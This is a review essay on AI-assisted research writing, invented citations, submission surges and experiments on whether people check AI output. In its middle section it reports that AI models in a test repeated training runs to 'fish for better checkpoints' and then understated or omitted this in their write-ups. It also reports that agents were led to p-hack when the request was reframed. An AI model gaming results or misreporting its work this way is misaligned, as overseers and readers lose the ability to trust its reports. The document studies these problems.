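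### What an invented reference reveals

An invented reference is strong evidence that no author looked up the source as cited, because the cited work doesn't exist. There are a few innocent explanations, such as a program garbling the title of a real article that an author had read, or an author leaving a sample reference in a template, but even then nobody checked the final list. A misquotation is weaker evidence that no author looked up the source, because an author may have read it and misunderstood it.

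How much more went unchecked is harder to say. As a rough guide,

expected invented references = references taken from a model without checking × share that the model invents

In experiments from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they supplied. At 20%, an author who takes five references from a model without checking them can expect one to be fake, though the other 45 in a list of 50 might come from years of careful reading. If a better model invents only 2%, the author would have to take all 50 from it unchecked to expect one fake.

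As models invent fewer references, each invented reference is evidence of more unchecked copying, and the total can fall even if authors check no more than before. An author who copies 50 references from a model that invents only 1 in 1,000 will usually have a list with no fakes, which an audit that looks for invented references will not detect. The 2025 figures therefore show a minimum amount of carelessness with the tools of that time, but can't be used to measure it over the long term.

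An invented reference is also weak evidence that the research itself is flawed. The data may be real and the analysis correct, and the fake citation may support only a background remark in the introduction. In Retraction Watch's article, the research-integrity specialist David Resnik argues that the response should depend on the citation's role in supporting the results. Fake citations are more serious in a review article, because the cited works are its evidence. If 18 of 30 sources don't exist, the review's conclusions have little support.

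Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, calls invented references "low-hanging fruit" in the same article and thinks AI-generated citations that are real but inaccurate or biased are a bigger problem. The older audits support this view. If medical authors seriously misrepresent their sources 8% of the time, a paper with 50 citations contains about four such cases. At the rate Zhao and colleagues found in PubMed Central, only about one in seven sets of 50 references would include an invented one. The two rates come from different samples, but the gap is wide. Nobody has measured on this scale whether AI drafting makes misrepresentation more or less common. A model given the cited article might well describe it more accurately than a hurried author working from memory.

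### Pressure or inexperience

Researchers whose papers contain invented references tend to have published few earlier papers. As with the higher risk of retraction early in a career, pressure could explain this, but so could inexperience. Newer researchers know less of the literature, so an unfamiliar title is less likely to make them suspicious. Zhao and colleagues offer this as one explanation, and note that younger researchers adopt new tools sooner. Someone working alone may also lack a supervisor to ask where a citation came from. Each of these would produce the same pattern even without pressure to publish.

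Experience doesn't always prevent these errors either. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* mentions an editorial by editors of a higher-education journal in which at least nine of the 31 references didn't exist or had the wrong journal or authors. Journal editors are experienced, and an editorial in their own journal is unlikely to decide their careers. A simpler explanation for such cases is that checking references is tedious and these looked right.

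The timing also suggests that the tools caused the change. Publication pressure can't have grown tenfold between 2023 and 2026, but the abilities of language models and the number of researchers using them changed a great deal. Constant pressure could still influence who checks. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that researchers need more publications and citations, and that she isn't surprised "that corners are being cut". Her opinion is informed, but neither team had data to test it. The teams knew how many papers the authors had written, but not when their contracts ended or what they stood to gain from another paper.

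One could use the invented references that Topaz's team identified to test whether pressure to publish leads to such references. The test would compare authors who had finished their doctorates equally long ago and worked in teams of the same size, but whose jobs depended on publications to different degrees. If those with more at stake had more invented references, inexperience could not explain the difference.

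### Papers made from a template

A paper whose references are all correct can still be nearly worthless. In 2025 Tulsi Suchak and colleagues described a surge of formulaic papers based on the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), whose data anyone can download. They searched for papers that linked a single factor, such as one substance in the blood, to a single health condition, and found 341 published over about a decade. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, compared with 190 in 2024 by 9 October.

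Such papers are easy to produce in bulk, because an author can keep the code and the text and replace the factor or the disease. With 100 factors and 50 conditions there are 5,000 possible pairs, and about 250 would be significant at the 0.05 level if none of the factors had any effect. If journals printed only the significant results, they would fill with false positives even if each author tested one pair and reported it honestly and accurately. A reader couldn't detect this problem from a single article. Suchak and colleagues found that the papers didn't allow for this risk. Some also used only part of the available years or participants without a clear reason, which is a common way to p-hack.

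The surge fits the finding from the cash-bonus countries that rewards for publishing increase submissions. It is weaker evidence about AI's role. Suchak and colleagues suspected that AI tools and paper mills were involved, but people can write such papers with a template and an ordinary statistics program, and nobody can tell from a count of publications which authors used a language model or whether they read what it wrote.

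## What journal and preprint records show about AI-written submissions

Journal records include the manuscripts that editors rejected, which audits of published papers miss, and preprint archives show what each author has posted over time. Researchers have used both to study whether AI has increased the number of papers, who submits the additional ones and how editors judge them.

### How fast submissions are growing

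ScholarOne, a platform many journals use to receive manuscripts, took in 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Dahl, its general manager. Growth the year before was 17%. Elsevier's submissions grew by over 20% in the first half of 2026, according to *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) from its parent company, RELX. Springer Nature received 3.1 million submissions in 2025, according to *Springer Nature's 2025 Annual Report shows increased impact and value* (2026), up from 2.3 million in 2024, according to Knowledgespeak's *Springer Nature reports growth in open access and AI-powered publishing enhancements*.

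Submissions have grown much faster than the number of papers that journals accept:

| | Period | Growth in submissions | Growth in accepted or published papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarOne journals | 2022 to 2025 | 43% (counted as decisions) | about 17% |
| Elsevier | first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | over 20% | 7% |
| Springer Nature | 2024 to 2025 | about 35% | about 12% |

The 17% follows from two of Dahl's other figures. Desk rejections on the platform rose by 72%, and the number of desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49.

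These totals count each submission separately, so a manuscript that three journals reject and a fourth accepts appears four times. More rejections therefore raise the totals even if nobody writes anything new.

The growth also has causes besides AI. Elsevier's submissions were already growing by over 20% according to both RELX's *first half results 2024 transcript* (2024) and its *first half results 2025 transcript* (2025), whereas growth in the high single digits used to be normal. RELX's chief executive, Erik Engstrom, attributes the rise to more researchers, more research spending and tools that make researchers more productive. He adds that worries about research integrity may be sending authors to better-known journals, and expects growth to slow to the low double digits. RELX earns more from higher volume, so it has reason to describe the growth as healthy, but these explanations are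 plausible and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

Dahl found the fastest growth at the smallest journals. Submissions in early 2026 rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, and 20% at those that had received over 1,500. Dahl notes that researchers in expanding fields could be finding new outlets, or authors could be sending careless AI drafts to the journals least able to screen them. Part of the gap may be statistical. If a journal that normally gets 20 manuscripts had a slow quarter with 12, it counts as small, and its return to normal looks like 67% growth.

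### Output after researchers take up AI

Finding out whether AI users write more papers requires following individual authors. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million were from arXiv, an average of about 15,000 a month, and the rest were from bioRxiv and SSRN.

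Researchers had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then used the differences in word choice to build a detector that flags abstracts a model probably helped to write. They counted an author as an adopter from the month of the author's first flagged abstract. Adopters then posted 36% more preprints on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors with no flagged abstracts.

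Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption produces a rise even if AI has no effect. The month before an author's first flag can't contain a flagged paper, so it tends to be a month with few papers. Later months have no such restriction, and a return to normal output looks like an increase. If a detector flags a share p of papers at random, and an author's monthly output varies randomly around a fixed average (following a Poisson distribution), the apparent increase is

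1 / (1 − p) − 1

With p = 0.2, this comes to 25%.

Renault and colleagues then repeated the arXiv analysis with flags that had nothing to do with AI. Their version of the AI detector gave an increase in output of about 43%. Random flags gave 35% on average, and flagging every abstract that contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave 45%. They conclude that this design can't establish an effect of AI on output, but they don't claim that there is none.

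In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the problem is real but argue that it explains only part of the increase. The false increase depends on how many papers the detector flags, so they flagged papers at random at the detector's actual rate. The detector still gave a larger increase, by 13% or 20% depending on how strict it was. They also avoided using the misleading month by identifying adopters from their 2023 papers and comparing the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17% or 25%, while the same procedure found almost no change before ChatGPT. That comparison has no control group, so its result includes any general growth in preprints. Another comparison, with a control group that included future AI users, gave about 7%, which they consider a lower bound.

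AI users seem to post more papers, but the increase is probably much smaller than first reported. Its cause is uncertain, because a researcher with three finished studies to write up has both more to post and more reason to use AI. Kusumegi and colleagues make no causal claim. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of the social and behavioural sciences by Filimonovic and colleagues, in which AI adopters were 15% more productive in 2023 and 36% more productive in 2024. Filimonovic and colleagues also inferred AI use from the text, so their study has some of the same weaknesses.

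### Polished prose and weak papers

Editors skim far more manuscripts than they read closely, and good writing used to be a rough sign of a careful author. To test whether it still is, Kusumegi and colleagues measured writing complexity with the Flesch score, which combines sentence length with syllables per word, and checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers.

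A year and a half is a short time to get a paper published, so many good preprints would have counted as failures. However, the pattern also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and publication delay does not affect those scores.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often hides weak research. Another possibility is that complexity in AI-assisted papers partly reflects how little their authors edited the model's text. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no record of how authors produced their abstracts.

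Anna Wexler edits a bioethics journal. In Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026), she says AI puts "a kind of sheen on articles", so they sound better although the underlying argument isn't there.

Easy rewording also makes repetition harder to spot. Wang and colleagues report that Maupin and colleagues searched 3,465 papers based on the American health survey NHANES and found that 411 effectively repeated others. In a separate demonstration, Maupin's team produced three differently worded manuscripts in about two hours each, and none overlapped enough with any one source to trigger a warning from text-matching software.

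### Nearly 7,000 submissions to one journal

Four editors of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, analysed all 6,957 initial submissions to the journal from January 2021 to February 2026, including those it rejected within days (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026, *More Versus Better*).

They scored each abstract with Pangram, a commercial AI detector. A score of 0% means the text appears to be entirely human-written, and 100% means it appears to be entirely AI-written. Pangram's developer says it classifies 99.84% of human texts correctly. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 11 abstracts if people had written all 6,957. In an independent test by the economists Jabarian and Imas, Pangram flagged fewer than one human text in 1,000 and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of AI texts. Almost all the journal's submissions from before ChatGPT also scored as human.

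Those error rates are less informative about texts that mix human and AI writing. The editors used AI to outline parts of their own article and smooth its phrasing, then revised it heavily, and it scored only 8.8%. An AI draft that authors rewrite can therefore pass as human writing. The editors also scored the full text of 230 manuscripts. High-scoring abstracts usually came from papers with heavy AI use throughout, but so did some low-scoring abstracts.

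Submissions were 42% higher in January 2024–November 2025 than in January 2022–November 2023, which includes the first year after ChatGPT's release. AI-assisted papers account for the whole increase, since the number of submissions with little or no AI writing fell. By February 2026, more than half of all submissions showed some AI writing.

The scores alone don't establish Gartenberg and colleagues' conclusion that AI drove the growth. Suppose a journal used to get 100 human-written papers a month and now gets 60, along with 82 AI-assisted ones. Researchers might have written 40 of those 82 without AI. The other 42 may exist because AI made writing easier, or because the field is growing and its new authors use AI like everyone else. The actual rise was twice the size of the one during the COVID-19 pandemic, which makes AI a likely cause of much of it, but one journal's records can't rule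 out other causes.

The outcomes for papers submitted after ChatGPT's release differ sharply by score:

| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light AI use did no visible harm, but editors desk-rejected more than two thirds of the most heavily AI-written papers. The gap in invitations to revise may be slightly exaggerated because heavily AI-written papers are more recent, and about 10% of them seem to have still been awaiting a decision, compared with 4% of the papers with the least AI writing.

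Gartenberg and colleagues believe that editors were judging quality and probably didn't recognise the writing as AI-generated. That is less certain for 2025, when many academics knew the style. The abstracts were also harder to read, with longer words and more jargon, although they used less passive voice and hedged less. Readability explains only a small part of the rejections.

When the editors compared papers by the same author, the link between AI writing and rejection was no longer statistically significant. The link may exist because authors whose papers tend to do badly use AI more, rather than because AI makes an author's work worse. But the comparison relies only on authors who submitted several papers with different amounts of AI writing, so it could easily miss a moderate effect.

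Some of these papers are published elsewhere after being rejected. Gartenberg and colleagues found that 1.9% of the 412 rejected manuscripts with scores above 70% had appeared in other journals, none of them selective, compared with 0.8% of rejected manuscripts with scores below 15%. The 1.9% is about eight papers, and many rejected manuscripts were probably still under review elsewhere.

### A test of publication incentives

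The editors also tested whether schools with stronger publication incentives sent more AI-written papers. Business schools rarely announce how much they reward publications, so the editors looked at what changed after 2005, when the University of Texas at Dallas introduced a ranking based on publications in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. Some schools then published much more in those journals, presumably because they had begun to reward such publications.

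Gartenberg and colleagues compared each school's average yearly output in the listed journals for 1990–2004 with its average for 2005–2020. They called a school a "responder" if its output had changed by more than the median. They then matched 48 responders with 48 other schools that had published about as much before 2005, and counted each school's monthly submissions from 2021 onwards. Their model was

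submissions = school's usual level + general level that month + β × (1 for a responder after ChatGPT, otherwise 0)

Here β is the additional change at responder schools after ChatGPT's release, in papers per school per month.

| AI score of abstract | β, all 96 schools | β, without mainland China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 0.101 | 0.067 |
| Below 15% | −0.005 | −0.009 |
| 15–30% | 0.060 | 0.048 |
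| 30–70% | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| Above 70% | 0.014 | 0.007 |

The 48 responder schools each sent about 0.10 more papers a month, or 1.2 a year, and the whole increase was in AI-assisted papers. Together they sent about five more papers a month. The journal's submissions rose from roughly 97 a month before ChatGPT to 121 afterwards, so these schools would account for about a fifth of the rise. Submissions to the journal *Science* likewise increased from countries that introduced cash bonuses.

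The measure of incentives is crude. A school may have published more after 2005 because it hired more researchers or better ones, and such a school might also take up new tools sooner. Gartenberg and colleagues call their measure noisy and say the question deserves a more rigorous study. *More Versus Better, Part III*, a later essay for general readers by the Organization Science AI Task Force, acknowledges the analysis isn't perfect but still concludes that "incentives matter".

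The result also depends heavily on a few schools. When mainland China and Hong Kong were excluded, the estimate fell by a third and was no longer significant at the 0.05 level, although the exclusion removed only four of the 96 schools, judging by the number of observations. Strong incentives at those four schools could explain the drop, but so could rapid growth in Chinese research.

School size alone probably doesn't explain the result. Responders published more in 2005–2020, so they probably also submitted more in 2021, and the same percentage rise would add more papers at those schools. If one school sends four papers a year and another sends two, a 50% rise adds two papers at the first and one at the second, even if they respond to AI in the same way. But by the same reasoning, human-written submissions to the journal, which fell over this period, should have fallen further at the responder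 schools, and the estimate for those papers is close to zero.

More than half of the additional papers were in the 15–30% group, which editors treated at least as well as human-written papers. The increase in papers with scores above 70% was small, and with the Chinese schools excluded, it was too small to distinguish from chance. If incentives caused the rise, they mostly led to more papers written with moderate AI help. The test is weak evidence that they led to many careless papers.

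### Authors who write in a second language

Most leading journals publish in English, so authors who learned it as a second language spend more time on writing than native speakers do. AI could remove much of this disadvantage. In the original preprint study, Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that AI adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% more papers on arXiv and 89% more on bioRxiv and SSRN. For adopters with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the estimates ranged from 24% to 46%.

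Names only roughly indicate a person's first language, and the dating problem affects these estimates too. The false increase grows with the share of papers that the detector flags, so if second-language authors use AI for more of their papers, part of their apparently larger gain is false.

The records of *Organization Science* are less encouraging. Editors desk-rejected papers from teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries more often than papers from other teams. The gap was 32 percentage points after Gartenberg and colleagues adjusted for AI use and readability. In both groups, papers with heavy AI writing were desk-rejected more often. Among papers that reached reviewers, AI writing was associated with more rejections for teams with at least one author in an English-speaking country, but made little difference for the rest.

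Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI isn't levelling the playing field. But they compared different papers, so they can't show how an author's paper would have fared without AI. Authors who struggle most with English may rely on AI most, which would make it look less helpful than it is.

AI can also help an author without improving the odds for any one paper. Someone who writes two papers a year in English, each with a 10% chance at a leading journal, can expect one acceptance there every five years. If AI saves enough writing time for a third paper of the same quality each year, the wait falls to a little over three years, and editors receive 50% more manuscripts from that author.

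### AI writing and checking

An AI-detection score doesn't show whether anyone checked the paper. A Korean psychologist might write a careful draft in Korean, have a model translate it, and compare every sentence and reference with the original, and the abstract could score above 70%. Another author might write every sentence by hand but report numbers from AI-written code that nobody tested, and that paper could score close to zero.

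None of these studies recorded whether authors had checked their manuscripts, so the evidence for a link between pressure and unchecked drafts comes largely from the judgment of people who handle submissions.

Dahl thinks the pressure to produce papers is intense, and argues that AI drafting is easier to justify than buying a paper. Someone who buys from a paper mill has to find a seller and pay, and knows this is wrong, but an author who uses AI can think the research and ideas are still their own and the tool only helped with the writing. Dahl believes most such authors don't see themselves as doing anything wrong, even when they miss a made-up citation.

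Gartenberg and colleagues suggest two reasons why heavily AI-written papers do badly. Some authors may turn to AI as a last resort, hoping that polished prose will rescue a weak manuscript. Others may accept what a model writes with little scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". Only the second is a failure to check, because an author with a weak manuscript may know what is wrong with it and submit it anyway.

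## Experiments on whether people check AI output

Researchers can test whether people check AI output by giving them AI answers that the researchers know are wrong and counting how many they accept. These experiments are useful because journal records can't show whether an author read an AI draft critically. The results matter more for research papers if AI tools often make mistakes that an author would have to catch.

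### Mistakes in AI references and AI-run research

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten language models for references in four fields and collected 69,557 citations. A program searched three scholarly databases for each citation and scored the closest match from 0 to 100, mostly on the title. Naser counted any citation that scored below 80 as invented.

The share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5-mini did much better than GPT-4o-mini (45.3%), but Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). These rates are somewhat too high. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the supposedly invented references, and 8 turned out to be real. Many of the ten models were also small and cheap, and a stronger model that looks up each source before citing it should do better.

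All ten models invented more references when Naser asked for recent work than for classic work, probably because recent papers appear less often in their training text. Naser also describes a test by Linardon and colleagues, in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Fake references are therefore more common for recent work and less familiar subjects, where an author is less likely to be suspicious of an unfamiliar title.

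The models gave no formal references in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for them. But Topaz's AI tool added a fake reference while polishing a commentary, perhaps because models tend to add citations to text that already has some. Comparing models helps somewhat. When at least three gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time, but at that rate a list of 50 would still contain about two fakes.

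Mistakes in AI-run research are harder to catch by looking things up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training language models. When the models struggled, both repeated nearly identical training runs. Results vary by chance from run to run, so repetition can make a useless method look good, just as a psychologist can get a significant result by running the same small study several times.

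According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote in its transcript that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement, and Sol's achieved 15% of the gain from a method that human researchers had recently published. Owen and Bye couldn't tell whether the models were cheating deliberately or confused.

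In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' authors reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. But the agents abandoned their best ideas after tests on small or artificial data sets, then presented the failed tests as substantive findings. One reviewer called the step from a few failed tests to a general conclusion "a huge leap".

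The reviewers rejected both papers, although knowing that AI had written the papers may have made them stricter. An author who checked only the numbers would have found little wrong, because the agents supplied code that reproduced every result. AI reviewing tools had already raised many of the human reviewers' objections, so an author who read the AI reviews would have been warned. The agents responded to those reviews by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

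AI agents do better when the task is well defined. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers, and the three best agents found an effect in the same direction as the original paper over 85% of the time. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work.

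### Asking for a significant result

An AI agent can try many analyses far faster than a psychologist can, so researchers have tested whether agents will p-hack on request. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Asher and colleagues had two coding agents analyse four political science data sets that contained little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But when the experimenters described the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents systematically tried different versions of the analysis. Results were most inflated where the study design left the most choices open.

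Balani and Panda's own experiment kept the statistics fixed and varied only the instructions for interpreting them. They gave a model summaries of four kinds of result:

- a real effect
- an apparent effect that something else explained
- no effect in a study large enough to detect one
- no significant effect in a study too small to settle the matter

They combined each summary with each of four instructions and collected 480 reports, which a second language model graded against the correct interpretation. When instructed to hunt for any sign of significance, the first model almost never claimed an effect that wasn't there. But all 30 of its reports on the small study reached the wrong conclusion, mostly by treating the lack of a significant result as good evidence of no effect. When the model was instructed to be brutally critical, 29 of its 30 reports on the real effect wrongly cast doubt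 on it.

Some people ask AI agents at work to look for statistically significant results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that some experimenters comparing versions of a product asked an AI agent whether "any 7-day period" had a significant result, or asked it for valid reasons to drop a particular date, and that they occasionally succeeded.

If a four-week experiment has no real effect, testing each week separately gives about a 19% chance of at least one false positive. Testing every possible seven-day period raises that chance. Such searches used to be limited because they took an analyst hours. The team behind the agent now audits its sessions for them.

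A user's expectations can also make an agent a worse checker. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Codex got 62.1% of tasks right with ordinary instructions and 74.1% when the instructions nudged it to confirm the published result. The score of another agent, Claude Code, barely changed. But according to the blog article *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), the nudge lowered Codex's success rate from 90% to 60% at identifying results that could not be reproduced. An agent that leans towards confirming results will look more accurate when most of them are sound, but it will miss more of the bad ones.

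An author who asks a model to confirm a finding may therefore get a weaker check than one who asks it to look for errors. But Balani and Panda's results suggest that a harshly critical instruction would also produce false alarms.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simplified flight simulator. Some also had a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to report an event, these students missed it far more often than students who had only the gauges. Many also followed a wrong instruction from the computer, even though the gauges contradicted it.

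Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran similar experiments with a chatbot. They tested for cognitive surrender with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory tried seven puzzles. A third of them worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

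| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8% makes the harm look greater than it was. For every 100 puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, people consulted it on about 53 and adopted its answer on 42, but they got only about 14 more puzzles wrong than people without a chatbot did. In most of the 42 cases, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

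Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. Their average confidence rating was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

### A countdown and a reward

Shaw and Nave's second experiment tested the effect of time pressure on 485 people, about half of whom had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit did not make people more likely to accept wrong AI answers. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for people with no time limit. Time pressure did reduce the overall share of puzzles people got right, from 51.9% to 38.9%.

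Shaw and Nave's pooled experiments gave some evidence that time pressure raised the odds that people would adopt a wrong chatbot answer rather than reject it and find the right one. The estimate is very uncertain, with an odds ratio of 3.19 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88. Much of the change came from people who rejected the chatbot's answer but then failed to solve the puzzle themselves. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they found the right answer in 6.2% of cases under time pressure, down about 12 percentage points, and tried to correct it but failed in 13.8%, up about 8 points.

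A 30-second countdown is an imperfect substitute for a publication deadline. Typing a question to the chatbot uses some of the 30 seconds, so a participant in a hurry may have reason to avoid it. An author, by contrast, saves time by using an AI draft and spends extra time only on checking it.

The third experiment tested the effect of rewards and feedback on 450 people recruited online. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They still accepted most of the wrong chatbot answers they consulted, but they rejected 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% for people without the reward or feedback. They also adopted more of the chatbot's correct answers, so they were better at judging it and not simply more suspicious of it.

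Everyone who got the money also got the feedback, so the experiment can't show which one helped. Authors seldom get feedback like this. When a published paper contains an invented reference, its authors usually hear nothing about it, and the paper still counts towards promotion.

Publication pressure resembles paying people for each puzzle they finish, right or wrong, more than it resembles either of these conditions. Shaw and Nave did not test that payment scheme. It could lead people to check less even without a countdown, because they could earn more by moving on to the next puzzle.

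### Researchers looking for errors in real studies

Researchers may be more careful than volunteers solving puzzles. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested 288 people, from master's students to professors, in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science article using its data and code, look for errors and propose further tests. The experimenters randomly assigned each team to work without AI, use ChatGPT freely, or let ChatGPT lead. An error counted as major if, like a wrongly defined variable, it could affect the article's claims.

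| | No AI | ChatGPT as assistant | ChatGPT in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant could do everything the human-only teams could, yet they found fewer than half as many major errors. They found slightly more minor errors, but that difference could be due to chance. By comparison, the AI-led teams reveal little about people's willingness to check, because the rules barred them from reading the article, code or data themselves.

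Automation bias could explain the missed errors, if people searched less carefully after asking ChatGPT to search. Writing prompts and sorting through the answers may also have taken time away from reading the code. Among the assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT more tended to find more errors, which suggests that overreliance was not the main problem, but this comparison involves only 35 teams and is not statistically significant.

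These teams used 2024 ChatGPT models, which were much less capable than the agents Kohler and colleagues tested in 2026. With newer tools, the assisted teams might find more errors than the human-only teams. The participants also had little stake in the result, since they became co-authors of the study however well they did.

Because every team had seven hours, this experiment can't show how a tighter deadline would affect checking. Hill and Stein came closer to testing this when they asked scientists to imagine a rival, and those with a rival planned slightly fewer checks. But planning fewer checks on one's own experiment is different from accepting an AI's mistake.

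### Time, confidence and skill

Publication pressure most directly leaves authors less time for checking, because every hour of checking delays the next paper. The countdown experiment suggests that people in a hurry make more mistakes of their own and correct fewer of the AI's, but it provides little evidence that hurry makes them more willing to accept a wrong AI answer.

Some authors don't check because they trust the tool too much, and giving them more time might not help. Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong answers about three quarters of the time even with no time limit, and those who trusted AI more did so more often. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) discusses researchers who direct a project in plain language while AI agents do most of the work. It cites earlier research on automation, which found that people accept errors when they trust a tool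 too much and avoid useful tools when they trust them too little.

Pressure to publish could indirectly add to misplaced confidence, because an author who badly needs a significant result may be quicker to believe an AI analysis that provides one, as Simmons and colleagues were with their own analyses. People solving puzzles for 20 cents had no comparable reason to hope that a particular answer was correct.

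Other authors lack the skill to recognise an error. In the first puzzle experiment, people who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot when it was wrong. Looking up a reference takes almost no skill, so an invented reference is usually a sign of too little time, misplaced confidence or neglect. But noticing that an agent has merged two data sets incorrectly takes experience. Even an expert may not be able to tell from a write-up that an agent ran the same test many times, so someone has to read the agent's logs too.

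### From puzzles to signed papers

Authors have more reason to check AI output than the people in these experiments, because their names are on the paper and a mistake may embarrass them for years. They also have a better chance of catching errors, since they usually know the subject, can return to a draft the next day and may have co-authors who read it too. The 79.8% from the puzzles is therefore a poor estimate of the share of authors who would accept a fake reference. However, audits have found invented references in thousands of published papers, so putting their names on a paper doesn't guarantee that authors check it.

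In other ways, an author's task makes carelessness more likely. The chatbot was wrong on about half of the puzzles, but a good AI tool may be right nearly every time. This gives its user little reason to stay alert. Suppose a tool invents 2% of its references. An author who looks up one reference has a 98% chance of finding a real one, and after a dozen real ones, checking the rest may seem like a waste of time. But a list of 50 references has a 64% chance of containing at least one fake.

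## Cheap manuscripts, scarce reviewers and the new limits on authors

An author with an AI draft has to decide how much of it to check before submitting it. If the author cares only about the career consequences, checking pays when

cost of checking < (fall in the chance of getting caught × penalty) + (gain in the chance of acceptance × value of a paper)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking a manuscript takes 20 hours, an accepted paper is worth 200 hours of work, and getting caught with a serious error sets the author back the equivalent of 500 hours. Checking raises the chance of acceptance by 3 percentage points, which is worth 6 hours. If it also cuts the chance of getting caught by 2 points, that adds 10 hours, and the total gain of 16 hours is less than the 20 spent. If it cuts the chance by 10 points, the gain is 56 hours, well above the time spent. Checking breaks even at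 a cut of 2.8 points.

Journals seem to catch fewer authors than that. Maxim Topaz's team audited biomedical papers and found that publishers had acted on only 1.6% of those with fake references. At that rate, removing every fake saves an author 8 hours in this example, and the total gain of 14 hours is less than the time it takes. The true risk is somewhat higher, because more corrections may follow and colleagues can notice an error even if the journal doesn't act.

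Publication pressure can encourage checking in this calculation. If pressure doubles the value of a paper to 400 hours, the gain from better odds of acceptance rises to 12 hours, and an author with a 2-point risk should now check. Pressure discourages checking when it makes time scarcer or distant penalties less important. Someone whose contract ends next month may lose a whole submission by spending 20 hours on checking, and a retraction in three years matters little to someone who, without the paper, would have to leave academia.

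More directly, faster drafting gives authors less reason to check their work. An author who can produce another acceptable paper in 50 hours has no reason to value one at 200, so a 3-point gain in the chance of acceptance justifies only an hour and a half of checking.

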